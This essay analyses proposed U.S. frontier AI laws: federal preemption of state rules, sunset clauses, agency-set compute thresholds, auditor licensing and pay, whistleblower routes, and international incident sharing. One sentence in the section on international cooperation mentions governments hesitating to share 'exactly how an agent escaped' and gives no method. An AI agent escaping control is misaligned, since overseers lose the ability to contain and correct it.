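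Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. California then decides this is too weak and requires auditors to judge whether the plans are good enough.

The July text of the U.S. House bill would make its outside-audit requirement a ceiling that states couldn't exceed, so California couldn't enforce its own rule. Developers would have a single standard to meet, but if the federal audit missed something important, every state would have the same gap, and closing it would take a new act of Congress or federal regulation. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who describes state legislators as a backstop during the years when Congress stalled.

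Under the floor that Representative Trahan proposed in November, California's rule would remain in force. A developer could probably use the wider audit to satisfy the federal rule too, which would limit the extra cost. Other states and Congress could copy California's rule if it worked. But a mistake in it would do harm well beyond California if, for example, it made developers give many outsiders access to model weights and somebody stole a copy.

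A federal minimum that states can exceed makes more sense for audits than for paperwork. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer, so states may learn something when one of them tries another method. They would learn very little from having fifty different incident forms. Congress could require a single form and let states set stricter audit duties.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested another approach at a panel Keith reported on. He argued that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, courts could settle direct contradictions between state and federal law under ordinary conflict preemption. California's audit requirement would probably survive, since a company could obey both it and the federal law. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the same panel that companies want a harmonised national standard, which a federal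 minimum wouldn't guarantee.

### Who decides that a rule is "more protective"

Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether California's audit is more protective than the federal one. Congress gave a similar decision to a federal agency in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The agency decides whether a state's financial privacy law protects customers better than the federal law does.

An agency can decide sooner than a court and knows the subject better, but a president can influence it. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set its own limits on car emissions. For greenhouse gases, the agency refused a waiver in 2008, granted one in 2009, withdrew one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Each decision matched the views of the president then in office. A judge is harder to pressure but has to wait for a lawsuit.

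Congress could leave less to judgement by requiring a duty-by-duty comparison of state and federal law, as federal health privacy rules do. A state's 72-hour reporting deadline would then stand even if federal law overrode a weak audit clause in the same state law. Such a comparison doesn't help with rules that are stricter but less safe, such as a requirement that developers publish every test result, which could show attackers which weaknesses to look for.

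### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes building the national rule from state laws, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Congress would enact the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois measures, strengthen federal testing, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as children's safety and electricity.

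The plan suits a divided system because Congress wouldn't have to invent a compromise. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern points out that OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal version would meet less resistance from them. Their influence is also a weakness of the plan, because anything they kept out of the state laws might be missing from the federal one, and no state could add it.

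The states had also tested very little by then. Only S.B. 53 was in force, and it had taken effect just five months earlier. Congress would have copied the states' wording before anyone knew how well it worked.

Khan (2026) wrote a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, under the same title OpenAI used, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan worries most about timing, because Congress can displace state laws at once, but a federal testing regime needs methods, definitions and staff that may take years to build. In the meantime, developers could face no working state or federal law.

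The July FRONTIER Act could open a gap of this kind if courts read its preemption clause as covering existing state laws. The clause would take effect at once, before the federal duties begin. Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor, but not until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client. An official could postpone that duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

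OpenAI would also require a CAISI test of the most capable models before release, once the office has enough capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose one team takes 30 days to test each model and the deadline is 60 days. If five developers submit models at once, the team finishes two by the deadline, and the other three can be released without a completed test.

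OpenAI wants to prevent slow testing from discouraging gradual releases. Khan replies that OpenAI's rule would fail just when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed eight days after OpenAI that tests modelled on aviation should let the government block or reverse a release. This would stop more of the dangerous models, but also more of the harmless ones.

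### How a sunset clause changes the bargaining

The June 2026 discussion draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. An expiry date lets states regulate again if Congress does nothing, which changes what each side can demand.

In the earlier example, a safety advocate whose ideal policy was (8, 2) and an industry ally whose ideal was (2, 8) both accepted a package at (5, 5). The first number is the strictness of federal duties and the second is the extent of preemption. Suppose AI progress erodes the duties by half a point a year, to 3.5 after three years, and the advocate wants to restore them to 5. The restored package would be 4.2 from each legislator's ideal. The table shows their distances if they reach no deal.

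| What expires after three years | Policy without a deal | Advocate's distance | Ally's distance | Can they restore (5, 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3.5, 5) | 5.4 | 3.4 | No, because the ally prefers no deal |
| Preemption only | (3.5, 2) | 4.5 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Preemption and duties | (2, 2) | 6.0 | 6.0 | Yes |

An expiry date forces the ally to bargain to keep any preemption, whereas the ally can let the duties weaken if there isn't one. The advocate is strongest when only the preemption expires, and could then refuse a renewal at (4, 6) that would be acceptable if the duties expired too. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions an expiry date only for preemption, although the draft's main duties reportedly had the same time limit.

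Supporters also see a deadline as a way to hold Congress's attention. Representative Erin Houchin said the draft "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

Past sunset clauses give reasons to doubt how well they work. A temporary law can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A deadline can also end a law that most members of Congress favor. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had support in both parties, yet its protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

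Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's failed frontier bill, has a different objection: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The length of task that models can complete grows about 500-fold in three years if it doubles every four months, and 35-fold if it doubles every seven. With a shorter term, Congress would revisit the question sooner, but it has never passed a comprehensive AI law and would have to pass one every year or two.

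Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would put expiry dates on companies' charters instead of on laws. Under her National AI Charter Act framework, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, AI companies would have to renew a federal charter every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Gridlock in Congress would then block these larger companies, whereas gridlock over legislation now leaves them alone. Large developers would surely oppose this, and members of Congress could use each vote to extract favours.

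### Letting an agency update the law

Congress can also let an agency revise parts of a law without another vote. Under the July bill, an under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and review them every year. The same official would review the coverage thresholds every two years, taking into account advances that let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The official could only raise the compute threshold, even though such advances are a reason to lower it.

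Letting the official raise or lower the threshold, perhaps between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, would reduce missed rules. Companies just below the line would object, because one person could bring them under the law.

Even a willing official couldn't move very fast. The bill requires public notice and comment, and a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Khan cites a 2022 statute on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents it covers. But Khan defends notice and comment, because open consultation makes it harder for companies to shape rules in private.

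*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limits how far officials can stretch delegated powers. Herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court used the case to overturn a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and a judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

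Precise delegation is safer in court than vague delegation. A power to set a compute threshold by stated criteria should survive a legal challenge. If Congress regulated "dangerous models" without defining the term, a court could replace the agency's definition with its own. The Supreme Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance, which would probably include a rule that halted frontier training.

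Presidential control may be a bigger problem than the courts. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill doesn't protect that person from dismissal. A president who disliked the law could press for thresholds so high that the law covered hardly anyone, though a court might find that this violated the bill's criteria. An independent commission might not be much safer, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several such bodies while they challenged their dismissals in court.

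### Who pays and licenses the auditors

Outside auditors can check developers without giving another official a veto over each release. Under the July bill, developers choose and pay the auditors, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor would still have a reason to be lenient, because it wants the developer to hire it again.

There is good evidence on this from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

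The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Auditing a frontier model is also much harder than measuring smoke. But Congress could try the same approach by having the Commerce Department assign assessors and pay them from fees charged to developers.

Commerce would license the assessors of very large developers, and would have to revoke a licence if technology made an assessor's methods obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. An assessor could therefore warn too much to protect its licence, or too little to keep its client. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill allows them only where wilful misconduct by the assessor caused death or serious injury.

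If an assessor recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to explain its response. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough, which the developer must send to Commerce. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the advice, though Commerce could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

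Commerce can also order another assessment to check the first. But the bill doesn't specify whose opinion prevails if two assessors disagree, and it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a milder one. Trahan's November outline would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would settle more disputes, but it would also give a lenient or hostile official the final decision.

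Khan questions the need for private assessors. Such assessors are useful when officials have too many cases to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner and wouldn't depend on a client's fees. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, prefer a market of private auditors, with government and industry setting standards together. Five clients may support only two or three such firms. But a president can put pressure on government staff more easily than on private auditors, and CAISI's independence is already in doubt. Either group will need a clear standard, and as Schruers told Keith's panel, lawmakers first have to define what an audit measures.

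### When an agency does nothing

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee go to court if the Labor Department hasn't acted within 180 days. Asterisk explains that the bill would protect someone who reasonably believes that a model endangers the public, even if nobody has broken a law. The June draft protected only people who reported violations of federal AI law, and the July bill has no whistleblower section. Going to court would help the employee, but it wouldn't make anyone investigate the danger.

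The July bill has a similar route for enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for up to $1 million a day if the US attorney general doesn't. But if the US attorney general later sues over the same violation, the state's case has to wait, and a weak federal settlement could end it. States can opt in only under regulations from Commerce, so they might be unable to sue if the department doesn't act.

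Congress could instead set a strict default that applies when an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency hadn't finished by May 1990, companies would have to stop putting the remaining untreated waste in landfills. That gave industry a strong reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished them that month. An AI law could bar very large developers from releasing new models if Commerce had licensed no assessor within two years. Companies would fight such a clause hard, because an idle agency could delay useful products.

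Asterisk also recommends more technical staff outside the executive branch. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have proposed reviving it. A revived office wouldn't remove any veto points, but it could reduce the uncertainty that leads members of Congress to wait. Asterisk argues that expertise established by statute survives changes of administration better. Such expertise also needs secure funding, since the old office closed even though Congress never repealed its statute.

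Asterisk suggests giving state attorneys general access to a federally funded network of experts, based at the FTC and available on neutral terms. The FTC already employs technologists and brings cases with states. But in July 2026 it proposed to treat some state AI laws as preempted, so states might hesitate to rely on its advice. According to Asterisk, creating the network would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

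### International cooperation without a world regulator

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international agreements to compare one global AI body with many separate ones. A single body would have more political weight and avoid duplicate work, which would help countries that can't afford to staff many forums. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules could discourage countries from joining. The paper concludes that a well-designed body could help, but that locking in a bad one may be worse than fragmentation. That risk seems especially serious for AI, because members might have to renegotiate a treaty each time the technology changed.

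Governments can share warnings without creating such a body. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union signed it. The convention doesn't let any country close another's reactor, which probably made agreement easier. EU officials might have learned about the Hugging Face break-in before they read a company's blog post if there had been a similar agreement on AI.

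Shared reports would need a common definition of an incident and protection for sensitive details. The July bill would limit access to federal officials who need the information and to state attorneys general who opt in, with no provision for foreign governments. Officials may also hesitate to tell a rival country exactly how an agent escaped.

Mutual recognition would let governments rely on each other's tests. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, though each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. They first agreed to do this in 1998, but the arrangement did not cover human medicines from every EU country until 2019. In AI, the European AI Office could use results from Britain's larger testing institute and then apply EU law to them. The two would have to agree on which version of a model to test and whether to leave its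 safeguards on.

OpenAI supports common standards so that audits can count in several countries, but Khan warns that industry could influence one set of standards more easily than many. The June draft proposed standards coalitions with like-minded governments and excluded China unless the US trade representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules. A coalition without China would leave out most frontier developers based outside the United States.

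Recognizing another regulator's approval can also spread that regulator's mistakes. Regulators around the world relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But each country had kept the power to ground the aircraft. China did so the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. European officials then did their own review before letting the plane fly again. Governments that share AI tests could keep a similar power to suspend a model, although this would do little once people had downloaded its weights.
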